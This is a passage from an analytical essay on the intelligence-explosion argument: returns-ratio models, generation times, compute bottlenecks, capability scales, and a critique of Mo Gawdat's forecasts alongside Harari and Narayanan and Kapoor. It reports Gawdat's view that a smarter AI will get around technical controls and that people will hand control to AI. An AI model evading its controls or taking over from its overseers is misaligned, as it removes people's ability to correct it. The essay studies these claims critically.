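|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
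| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden, adjusted from computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of these ranges include values on both sides of 1, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the loop would accelerate. The main difficulty is measuring efficiency. Tadepalli pools four estimates of its growth that range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year, although the lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. He also has to combine growth rates from different periods. In his simulations, knowing how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

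In Tadepalli's model, AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, a requirement that the simpler models leave out. His central estimate for this is well above the threshold. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

The size of the ratio matters as well as whether it exceeds 1. The exponent is r = 1 + λ(1 − β/λ), so if λ were 0.5, Tadepalli's central estimate would give an r of about 1.03. Each doubling would then be only about 2% shorter than the last, and if the first took 12 months, the singularity would be about 45 years away. The singularity would be about five years away at the top of his range. At the bottom, each doubling would take about 50% longer than the one before.

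Davidson and Houlden get fast progress mostly from an initial jump in speed. They simulate what happens after a company introduces AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable systems, all thinking 30 times faster than a human. They assume that this alone makes software progress between 2 and 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. After that, the returns ratio determines whether the pace rises or falls. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth will.

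The initial jump can explain much of this. In the simulation, software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of total progress equals six years of software progress. A steady eightfold speed-up would produce that much within a year, without further acceleration. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

These simulations describe a time when AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They put the returns ratio at about 1, which means a doubling of efficiency has to make AI useful enough to double research effort. From past models, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point would have to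 raise research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. This assumes that Claude has made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff report, over a 16-point rise in the index. They think the staff's figure is very likely too high, so on this calculation the loop is still too weak for an explosion. But they expect the gain per point to grow, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

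### The time each generation takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, with every gain feeding back immediately. Real AI systems improve in steps, because a new model can't help with research until it is built. In August 2026 Ord showed how much this difference matters. He separates two quantities that the equation merges: how much capability rises in one turn of the loop, and how long that turn takes (the generation time).

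Take the equation dA/dt = A², starting from a capability of 1 and measuring time in years. Capability reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose instead that each generation takes a full year and adds A² to the capability of the last. The values are

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite at every date because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. A fixed generation time therefore rules out a singularity, however large the steps are.

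Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and capability to rise beyond every limit as the generations go on. If the total time is finite, adding the same amount of capability in each generation is enough, because infinitely many generations fit into that time.

The generation times must also shrink fast enough. Suppose the first generation takes 24 months and the nth takes 24/n months. The times approach zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation instead takes 24/n² months, the total is about 39 months. Ord reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same contrast in his models of self-improving computers, where a quadratic increase in speed was enough for a singularity but a linear one wasn't.

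Chalmers's speed explosion, with doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on, has the same arithmetic as an example that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, published in 1985. The series ends after four years, but the outcome is very different if no generation can take less than three months:

| Doublings completed | Computer speed | Months, no minimum | Months, three-month minimum |
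|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 48 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 51 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 63 |

The two versions are identical until the fifth doubling. After four years, computer speed is infinite in the original example and 32 times the starting speed in the version with a minimum. From then on, speed in the second version grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. There is no singularity, but after six years computers are more than 8,000 times faster than at the start.

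Some minimum length for a feedback loop seems very likely. Ord notes that loops in AI development take decades for a new way of manufacturing chips, months for better pretraining, and seconds for an agent that rewrites the program around it. The loops that take seconds change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the model itself gets better.

Eth and Davidson consider training time a serious obstacle but think developers could work around it, because more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which developers use part of each improvement to train faster, and their main conclusion held. Generation times don't fall to zero in either argument, but a long stretch of acceleration is possible without that.

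Ord thinks an explosion might pass through several phases. Human research first drives ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the time between AI generations falls towards the limit set by machine speed, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. The third phase depends on each generation improving by a constant percentage. If ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, the gains will shrink and growth will slow before any ceiling is close.

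He lists several possible ceilings:

- Intelligence itself has limits, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- A given amount of matter and energy can support only so much intelligence.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm.
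- Training data may lack information that some skills require, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it earlier.

Only the first of these is a limit on intelligence itself. An explosion could therefore stop far below that limit, and explosions that began with different systems could stop at different levels. Davidson and Houlden guess that after full automation, software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before reaching its limits, a range they call a massive uncertainty.

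Very rapid change doesn't require a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### Whether compute limits the loop

In the derivation of r, every extra AI researcher helps, even though the number of chips available for experiments stays the same. This may be wrong, depending on whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements.

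They are substitutes if more thinking can replace experiments, for example because better researchers choose one informative test in place of ten poor ones. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like lorries and drivers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. A common formula for research output is

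F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows what happens to output when labour grows and compute stays at 1, with equal weights on the two:

| Labour | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
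| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

In the complements column, a thousand times as much labour only doubles the output, and a million times as much would add almost nothing further. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the condition for an explosion on fixed hardware in each case. If the inputs are substitutes, λ must exceed β, as before. If σ is 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so λ(1−γ) must exceed β. If the inputs are complements, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

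To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then tried another specification, which accounts for the size of frontier models. As these models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs more compute, so the relevant input may be the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers, even as the price of compute fell. Under this specification, their estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make the inputs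 perfect complements.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, are too few to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every observation, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect their estimates, but the estimates would change if the true fraction varied over time. This would especially affect the result for near-frontier experiments, because assuming a constant fraction means assuming that the number of these experiments never changed.

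Other models of a software explosion have to make an assumption about this. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ equals 1, and Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments. Their estimates of the returns ratio therefore don't settle whether compute would stop the loop.

Eth and Davidson mainly reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if researchers keep testing ideas on models of the same capability. It doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because the company will also use the better algorithms to train a more capable frontier model. The stronger reply is that AI might get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, a skill Whitfill and Wu treat as constant. If it improved fast enough, each experiment would need a smaller share of the company's compute. However,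 small experiments can mislead, as Anthropic found.

Training compute could be a separate limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past algorithmic improvements brought their largest gains in very large training runs. If algorithms generally work this way, AI researchers might discover excellent methods that are of little use until the company has more chips. But compute was growing quickly throughout this period, so the pattern may have arisen because human researchers were looking for methods that worked well at large scale. With fixed compute, AI researchers might look for different methods.

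A company can also buy more chips. More capable AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more compute. This loop is slower than the software loop because it depends on factories, power supplies and investors, but it means a shortage of compute might only delay an explosion.

### What "twice as intelligent" means

All these equations need a number for capability, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the growth. The simplest example is Elo, the logarithmic scale for chess ratings. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year:

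| Year | Elo advantage | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Every column describes the same chess program, but its growth is linear on the Elo scale (r = 0 in the first equation) and exponential on the odds scale (r = 1), while its expected score levels off.

Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore often depends on the scale. Ord shows that whether there is a singularity depends less on the scale. If a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. More generally, if two scales rise without limit together, a singularity on one is also a singularity on the other.

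One measure of a system can become infinite while another stays finite. A machine that makes one mistake every 100 hours has a mean time between failures of 100 hours. If it stops making mistakes, that number becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's collection perfectly, whatever their length, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples, or at anything else the tasks don't test.

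Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring the whole loop. Stretching the capability scale changes how many points a better algorithm adds, but it also changes the value of each point in the opposite direction, so the effects cancel out. Their test can therefore show whether AI research is speeding itself up without deciding what a point is worth. But it covers only the capabilities that help with AI research. Those could improve rapidly while others improve much more slowly, especially in work that is hard to check.

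Even good measurements over a few years couldn't prove that a singularity was coming. Suppose capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would grow faster than exponentially but would not become infinite in a finite time. Ord's conditions concern the loop's entire future, so a value of r above 1 over a short period is only limited evidence of a coming singularity.

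Economists often define A as efficiency because efficiency has a clear unit. A system is twice as efficient if it does the same work with half the compute. Intelligence has no such unit. Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, while most benchmarks test skills the system already has. Even if researchers agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still need a reason to call the difference a doubling rather than a gain of 10%.

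## How Mo Gawdat and other commentators use the argument

Mo Gawdat is an Egyptian engineer and writer who worked for IBM and Microsoft, joined Google in 2007 and later became chief business officer of Google X. He didn't run Google X, though interviewers sometimes introduce him as its former head. He left Google in 2018 and published *Scary Smart*, his book on AI, in 2021. Since then he has repeated and revised the book's argument in many interviews and talks.

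Gawdat claims that AI is no longer a tool and that it has started to build better AI. He often makes the two claims together, but his reasons for them are different.

### "AI is not a tool"

In an interview about the book with Thought Economics, Gawdat says that technologies from the printing press onwards "conformed completely to our will". A programmer wrote the code and the machine carried it out. He thinks AI breaks this pattern because people teach it how to learn without knowing what it will do with that ability. He thinks gene editing breaks it too, because someone who releases a gene-edited rat can't control how the edit spreads. In his view, AI systems can also replicate and act independently.

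He exaggerates when he says that older programs ran "without a glitch every single time", but they do differ from trained models. When an ordinary program goes wrong, a programmer can usually find the lines of code responsible, whereas nobody wrote the rules that a trained model follows.

Gawdat's best evidence is a story from Google X, which he told in 2023 on *The Diary of a CEO*, the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett's podcast. According to The Singju Post's transcript, engineers had set up a farm of robot arms that kept trying and failing to pick up toys. One Friday an arm picked up a yellow ball. By Monday every arm could pick up every yellow ball, though nobody had told them how. Gawdat says this was when he decided to leave.

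The arms found their own method, but engineers had chosen the task and decided what counted as success. Gawdat goes much further and concludes that AI has free will and agency, is aware of its surroundings, and might end up with more emotions than people have. He defines fear, for example, as the judgement that a future moment is less safe than the present one. A flood-warning program could make that judgement without feeling anything, so the definition leaves out what most people mean by fear.

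The words "AI is not a tool" come from a discussion of ethics in the Thought Economics interview. Gawdat says that smashing an ordinary computer with a hammer would be wasteful, but smashing one that had memories, agency and free will would be a crime. His point there was about how people should treat AI, but by January 2026 he was talking about power. ZDNet Korea's *전 구글 X 임원, 충격 경고…"AI, 도구 아니라 인간의 주인 될 것* quotes him as saying that AI is not a tool but an infant that will become humanity's master. The article carries a note that its producers used Claude and ChatGPT to write it, so the exact wording is unreliable. However, the English title of the podcast episode behind it, London Real's *Mo Gawdat*, has the same image of an infant and a master.

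Neither version of the claim concerns the speed of AI progress. A gene-edited rat, for example, acts independently and reproduces, but it doesn't design better rats. Gawdat also doesn't rely on originality, since in 2023 he thought ChatGPT could not yet come up with anything truly new.

### AI that develops the next AI

Gawdat's reason for expecting an explosion is much closer to Good's. On Bartlett's podcast in August 2025, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he imagined hiring the best engineer in the world to develop the next AI model. In his view, once the best engineer is an AI, companies will give it the job. A brain much smarter than a human's will then be improving AI, and he calls the result the intelligence explosion. He considered "self evolving AIs" more important than the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that is better than people at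 everything.

His example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests score them. He thought it had improved Google's AI infrastructure by about 8%, but asked listeners not to quote him on that. Google DeepMind reported smaller gains when it announced the system in 2025, saying that AlphaEvolve had recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. In both cases AI helped to build AI, and the gains are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but each involves only a small part of the work.

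By late 2026 Gawdat was describing the process as already under way. Βλαχάκης (2026), in *Mo Gawdat*, reported in September that Gawdat expected an "agentic explosion" within a year and an unrecognisable world by the end of 2027. In November, according to Inc. Russia, he said neural networks could already write the next generation of AI. He also expected faster progress from long-horizon reasoning, in which many AI systems work together on a hard problem for a long time. Anthropic's figures support a weaker claim, since people there still chose the goals and supervised the work.

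Gawdat thinks nobody will stop this process. That is the first of the "three inevitables" from his book, which he explained to investors in May 2023 in a talk published as Walter Scott's *From the Moonshot Factory to Happiness* (2023):

- Nobody will stop the development of AI.
- AI will become smarter than people.
- Something will go out of control.

He bases the first on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. He argues that Google can't pause if its rivals continue, and the United States can't pause if China continues. In 2025 he applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, saying that once one company lets AI develop its next model, every competitor will copy it.

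This is a good reason to expect companies to try, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. Players can also escape a prisoner's dilemma if they can make a binding agreement. Gawdat told Thought Economics that a treaty to stop AI development was impossible because criminals would carry on. But in a later interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, he said he hoped for some kind of treaty partway through the troubles he predicts.

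### Human values and the handover to machines

Gawdat blames people for most of the danger from AI. In his view, AI magnifies whatever people use it for, and he told Info-Tech that most investment goes into killing, spying, gambling and selling. He expects mass unemployment, surveillance and enormous power for a few owners before any machine acts against humanity.

His remedy is to raise AI well. In the 2023 talk he compared AI to the infant Superman, whose adoptive parents could have raised him to be a villain. In his view, everyone who uses AI helps to raise it, and their behaviour matters more than technical controls, which he expects a smarter machine to get around.

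Gawdat expects the troubles to end when people give up control to AI, a handover he called "our salvation" in the 2025 interview with Bartlett. He argues that once one army lets AI run its weapons, human generals on the other side will be too slow to respond, so every army will have to do the same. He calls this the second dilemma. He predicts that some general will then order an AI to kill a million people, and that the AI will instead settle the conflict with the enemy's AI in a microsecond.

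Gawdat appeals to physics to explain why the machines would be so peaceful. He argues that the universe tends to move from order to chaos, that intelligence brings order back, and that the greatest intelligence does this with the least waste, including the least waste of lives. But what counts as waste depends on the goal, and a machine could carry out a massacre very efficiently. Gawdat had made a similar point himself when he told Thought Economics that an AI trying to solve climate change without people's interests in mind would start by getting rid of people. He also contradicts himself in the Info-Tech interview, where he calls intelligence "a force without polarity", neither good nor bad, and a few minutes later says that superior intelligence is altruistic by definition.

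A more modest version of his hope is that AI will learn decent values from people, since most people disapprove of killing. This is more plausible, but it depends on how AI is trained, not on how intelligent it becomes. Specialists disagree about how reassuring current models are. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discuss how much it matters that today's AI systems seem fairly nice, when future ones might far outnumber and outthink humans.

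Gawdat says he used to think people could still change course, but by August 2025 he had come to believe that a dystopia lasting 12 to 15 years was unavoidable. This change is smaller than it sounds, because his 2023 talk already included a dangerous "teenage" stage of AI from 2027 to 2037, followed by adulthood and utopia. In October 2026 he again said the outcome depended on human choices. Libertatea's *Avertismentul unui fost director Google*, a Romanian report of a talk, quotes him as saying that it depends on the values with which people program and use the machines.

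His dates have moved as well:

| When he spoke | AI smarter than people | AI a billion times smarter | Troubles end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | By 2025 | 2045 | Around 2037 |
| August 2025 | By 2026 | – | After 12 to 15 years |
| October 2026 | Within 12 months | 2037 | – |

In 2025 Gawdat recalled that in 2023 he had forecast AGI for 2027, but the published version of his May 2023 talk gives 2025 at the latest. His estimates also vary within the Info-Tech interview, where he first puts the second dilemma 12 to 15 years away and later five to seven, or 12 at most.

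A missed deadline doesn't show that the next one is wrong, and some specialists now expect very fast progress. According to Patel, Kokotajlo sees a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil sees a chance of about 20%. Gawdat speaks of inevitability rather than odds, although he told Info-Tech that he means only his own conviction and that anyone who claims to know the future is arrogant.

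### What he takes from Good and what he leaves out

Gawdat keeps Good's central claim that a machine better than people at designing machines will take over the design work. In his version of the "last invention", which Solis quotes in *AInsights*, he predicts "the end of innovation done by our brains", because the smartest person in the room invents everything. Good made the weaker claim that people would no longer need to invent anything, provided that the machine stayed docile. Gawdat drops this condition because he doesn't believe anyone can keep a smarter machine under control, and he relies on its upbringing instead.

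Good's argument requires people to be willing to continue developing AI, but Good doesn't explain why they would be. Gawdat cites the race between companies and countries as a reason to think they will be.

An intelligence explosion doesn't require free will, which is an addition to the argument. In Gawdat's own example, engineers use computer-aided design software to design better computers, which then run better design software. He told Thought Economics that this loop took 50 or 60 years to bring the industry to its present state. Design software is a tool, so tools can take part in a self-improving loop. Whether such a loop becomes an explosion depends on how long each cycle takes and how much improvement it brings.

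Gawdat thinks quantum computers might shorten each round of self-improvement by cutting months of AI training to a microsecond. He cites an experiment in which Google's Sycamore processor did a calculation in 200 seconds that, he says, would take the fastest conventional computer 10,000 years. But Google chose that calculation because it suited a quantum computer. It had little to do with training AI, and a large speed-up on one kind of problem doesn't carry over to others.

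Gawdat says even less than Good about how much each round of self-improvement adds. Good guessed that doubling the cost of a human-level machine might produce an ultraintelligent one. According to *ChatGPT a un QI de 155 et une capacité de mémoire*, a French report of his remarks, Gawdat said in 2024 that more compute and data would keep AI growing exponentially even without new breakthroughs. That growth would come from chip factories and data collection, and it could happen without AI designing anything. Like Good's argument, Gawdat's claim assumes that compute and data won't run short.

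### A billion times smarter by 2037

Gawdat's most striking forecast comes from the October 2026 talk. Infobae and Libertatea both report him as saying that AI capability doubles every 5.7 months and that AI could be a billion times smarter than humans by 2037. Thirty doublings multiply a quantity by 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. They take

30 × 5.7 = 171 months

which is 14 years and three months. If AI matched humans in October 2026, it would become a billion times smarter in January 2041. If it doesn't match them until October 2027, the date moves to 2042.

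An earlier starting point would fix the arithmetic. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and 171 months from then ends in June 2037. Gawdat said in 2023 that ChatGPT had an IQ of 155, close to the 160 he gave for Einstein. But AI that matched humans in March 2023 and doubled every 5.7 months would have been almost 190 times as smart as them by October 2026. That contradicts Gawdat's prediction in October 2026 that AI would overtake the smartest human within the next year.

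A shorter doubling time would also work. Gawdat has used several. He spoke to Thought Economics of doubling "every year", and Mail.ru's *Бывший топ-менеджер Google сравнил нынешний ИИ с первой версией Windows* reports "about every five months". The table starts each calculation in October 2026, with AI at human level:

| Doubling time | Months for 30 doublings | End date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 360 | October 2056 |
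| 5.7 months | 171 | January 2041 |
| 5 months | 150 | April 2039 |
| 5.7 months at first, each doubling 2% shorter | 130 | August 2037 |
| 4 months | 120 | October 2036 |

A small acceleration is therefore enough for the predicted date to hold. ZDNet Korea reports that Gawdat said growth is now doubly exponential because AI builds better AI, which would make the doublings shorter. Tadepalli's central estimate implied about the 2% shown in the table for AI systems that already do all the research, though his range also allows for doublings that get longer.

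Gawdat's date of 2037 may not come from a calculation. He was already using it in 2023 as the year when AI would reach adulthood. Verdict quotes a sceptic named Valle who wondered why Gawdat had picked that year.

None of these reports gives a source for the 5.7 months, but it most likely comes from research on training compute. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Their detailed results give 5.7 months for ordinary-sized models between 2010 and 2022. Gawdat likewise compares his figure for AI with the slower historical growth of computing power. The "five months" may also come from research on training compute, since Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 gives that doubling time.

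If this is the source, the figure measures an input to AI, not intelligence. ZDNet Korea quotes Gawdat as saying that processing power has grown about 100 billion times since Intel's first microprocessor in the early 1970s, though at the rate he gives, one doubling every 24 months, it would have grown less than 200 million times. Even growth of 100 billion times would not mean that computers had become 100 billion times more intelligent. More compute does make AI more capable, but not necessarily in proportion, as Thorstad's examples from chess and protein folding suggest.

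Training compute also can't easily keep doubling for that long. Suppose a large training run now draws 100 megawatts, and chips become a thousand times more energy-efficient. A run of the same length with a billion times the compute would still draw 100 terawatts, nearly 30 times the world's average electricity output. Better algorithms could replace some of that compute, but past growth in compute isn't evidence that they will replace so much.

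The four-month row of the table uses Anthropic's estimate for METR's time horizon, which does measure what AI can do. At that rate, thirty doublings would take slightly less time than Gawdat forecasts, but the result is hard to interpret. The time horizon would grow from 16 hours to more than eight million years of human work. A system that could finish such a task would be extraordinary, but the number describes the length of the task and doesn't mean that the system is a billion times more intelligent.

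Gawdat's IQ figures have the same problem. He told Bartlett that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than its predecessor, and that another tenfold gain would mean an IQ of 1,600. An IQ score measures where someone stands compared with other people. The average is 100 and a standard deviation is usually 15 points, so 1,600 would be 100 standard deviations above average, far beyond what the tests can measure. A person with an IQ of 160 also isn't twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 80. Without an agreed scale of intelligence, "a billion times smarter" has no definite meaning, and no observation in 2037 could confirm or refute it.

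### Harari: an agent, not a tool

The historian Yuval Noah Harari also says that AI is not a tool, but his argument doesn't require AI to have free will or feelings. In *Nexus* (2024) he calls AI an agent because it can make decisions and create ideas by itself. People decided how to use earlier inventions, however powerful those were. A printing press can't choose which books to print, and a bomb can't choose its target.

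One of Harari's main examples is Facebook in Myanmar, where hateful posts spread widely before and during the violence against the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017. Facebook's managers wanted users to spend more time on the site. They didn't program the recommendation algorithms to promote hatred, but the algorithms learned that outrage kept people engaged and showed them more of it. This is a strong case for Harari's view because the software was far less capable than a person and still made choices with serious consequences. It shows that an AI system can make decisions in place of people without being superintelligent or conscious.

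A critic can reply that people chose the goal, installed the algorithms and could have switched them off. This makes Facebook responsible for what happened, but it doesn't fully answer Harari's point that nobody made the individual decisions. Whether a system counts as an agent depends on how much independence the definition requires.

Harari and Gawdat draw opposite lessons from a similar distinction. TechRider contrasts Gawdat, who is eager for a more intelligent being to take charge, with Harari, who wants people to act early to avoid losing control. Harari's distinction does little to support the claim of an intelligence explosion, because the algorithms in Myanmar chose what millions of people saw but didn't build better algorithms.

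### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate species with a future of its own. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

Their best argument is that inventions take time to have large effects. Researchers first have to turn a new method into a useful product. Companies then have to adopt the product and reorganise their work around it, which usually takes longest. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings and production lines decades later. Safety rules and the harm mistakes can cause slow adoption further in areas such as medicine. A sudden jump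 in what AI can do in a laboratory therefore needn't cause sudden economic change.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. A very capable system can do little in the world unless people give it money, access and authority, and people can limit all three. When Gawdat predicts that everyone will hand over control to AI, he treats this choice as already made. His strongest reply is that a company or an army that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have good reasons to keep control, because a system that fails unpredictably is expensive to use, and regulators can strengthen those reasons.

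Their argument about slow adoption is strongest for hospitals, banks and factories. It is weaker for AI research, where the company that makes a model is also its first user and faces no sales process and few outside rules. AI could therefore improve rapidly inside these companies while change remains slow almost everywhere else, at least until the companies need more revenue, chips or real-world data than the rest of the economy can supply.

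## Originating something new: the first sense of "creator"

When Gawdat said in 2023 that ChatGPT couldn't yet come up with anything truly new, he was repeating one of the oldest objections to intelligent machines. Ada Lovelace raised it in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. She suggested that it might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the rules of harmony in a form it could work with, but in her view the ideas would still come from people.

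Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replied to the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't simply grow out of what they were taught. He rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone, because machines often surprised him, usually when he hadn't worked out the consequences of his own instructions. He thought people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

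The reply about surprise is the weaker one, since dice also surprise people. The reply about teaching is harder to rebut, because anyone who dismisses a model's ideas as recombined training data has to explain what people do with their education that is so different.

Turing also compared minds to atomic piles, a comparison that matters more for the intelligence explosion. Most minds, he wrote, are like a pile below its critical size and produce on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive. A few minds are "supercritical", and a single idea can lead them to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. Yudkowsky's reactor example has the same structure, with neutrons in place of ideas. A machine that originates one idea is enough to refute Lovelace, but a chain reaction requires ideas that lead to more ideas.

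### What counts as new

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden proposed the best-known definitions of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the mind that produces it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A child who independently works out a known proof of Pythagoras's theorem is creative only in the psychological sense. Historical creativity therefore depends on what others have done as well as on how the thinker reached the idea.

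Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does.
- Exploratory creativity finds something unnoticed within an accepted set of rules, such as a new opening in chess.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and arrived at new geometries.

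Boden thought that most professional scientists and artists make a respectable living from exploration, so calling a machine's work exploratory does not belittle it. The same idea can count as exploration or transformation, depending on which rules one takes as fixed.

### A Go move and a faster program

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals almost never played at that stage. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

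People had supplied the rules, the goal of winning and a large collection of human games. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from these games and then improved by playing against itself. It estimated the chance that a human would play move 37 at about one in 10,000, but its search indicated that the move was good. The designers couldn't have ordered this move, because none of them played nearly well enough to find it. That makes Lovelace's objection hard to maintain. The move was exploratory because it stayed within the rules of Go, but to players who had learned that such moves were bad, it may have seemed closer to a change in the rules.

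A machine can originate something new without starting an intelligence explosion. AlphaGo had done so by 2016, but it could only play Go, and its discovery didn't help it design anything.

AlphaEvolve is a more relevant case because it improved the training of the models it runs on. It keeps a population of candidate programs and repeatedly varies the better ones, and the user normally provides the evaluator that scores them (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that users also write the problem statement and usually a simple first program, and that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

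For Gemini, AlphaEvolve worked on a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces. Google DeepMind reported that the kernel ran 23% faster, which produced the 1% cut in Gemini's training time. These two figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time:

0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053

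Even an infinitely fast kernel could therefore have saved only about 5%. The engineers had chosen the target and defined success, and AlphaEvolve searched for solutions. The same method has produced results of more general interest, such as a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

### Proofs that a computer can check

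OpenAI published a much larger set of possibly original results on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 mathematical problems, and the company released the 722 manuscripts it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, roughly one for every eleven problems attempted.

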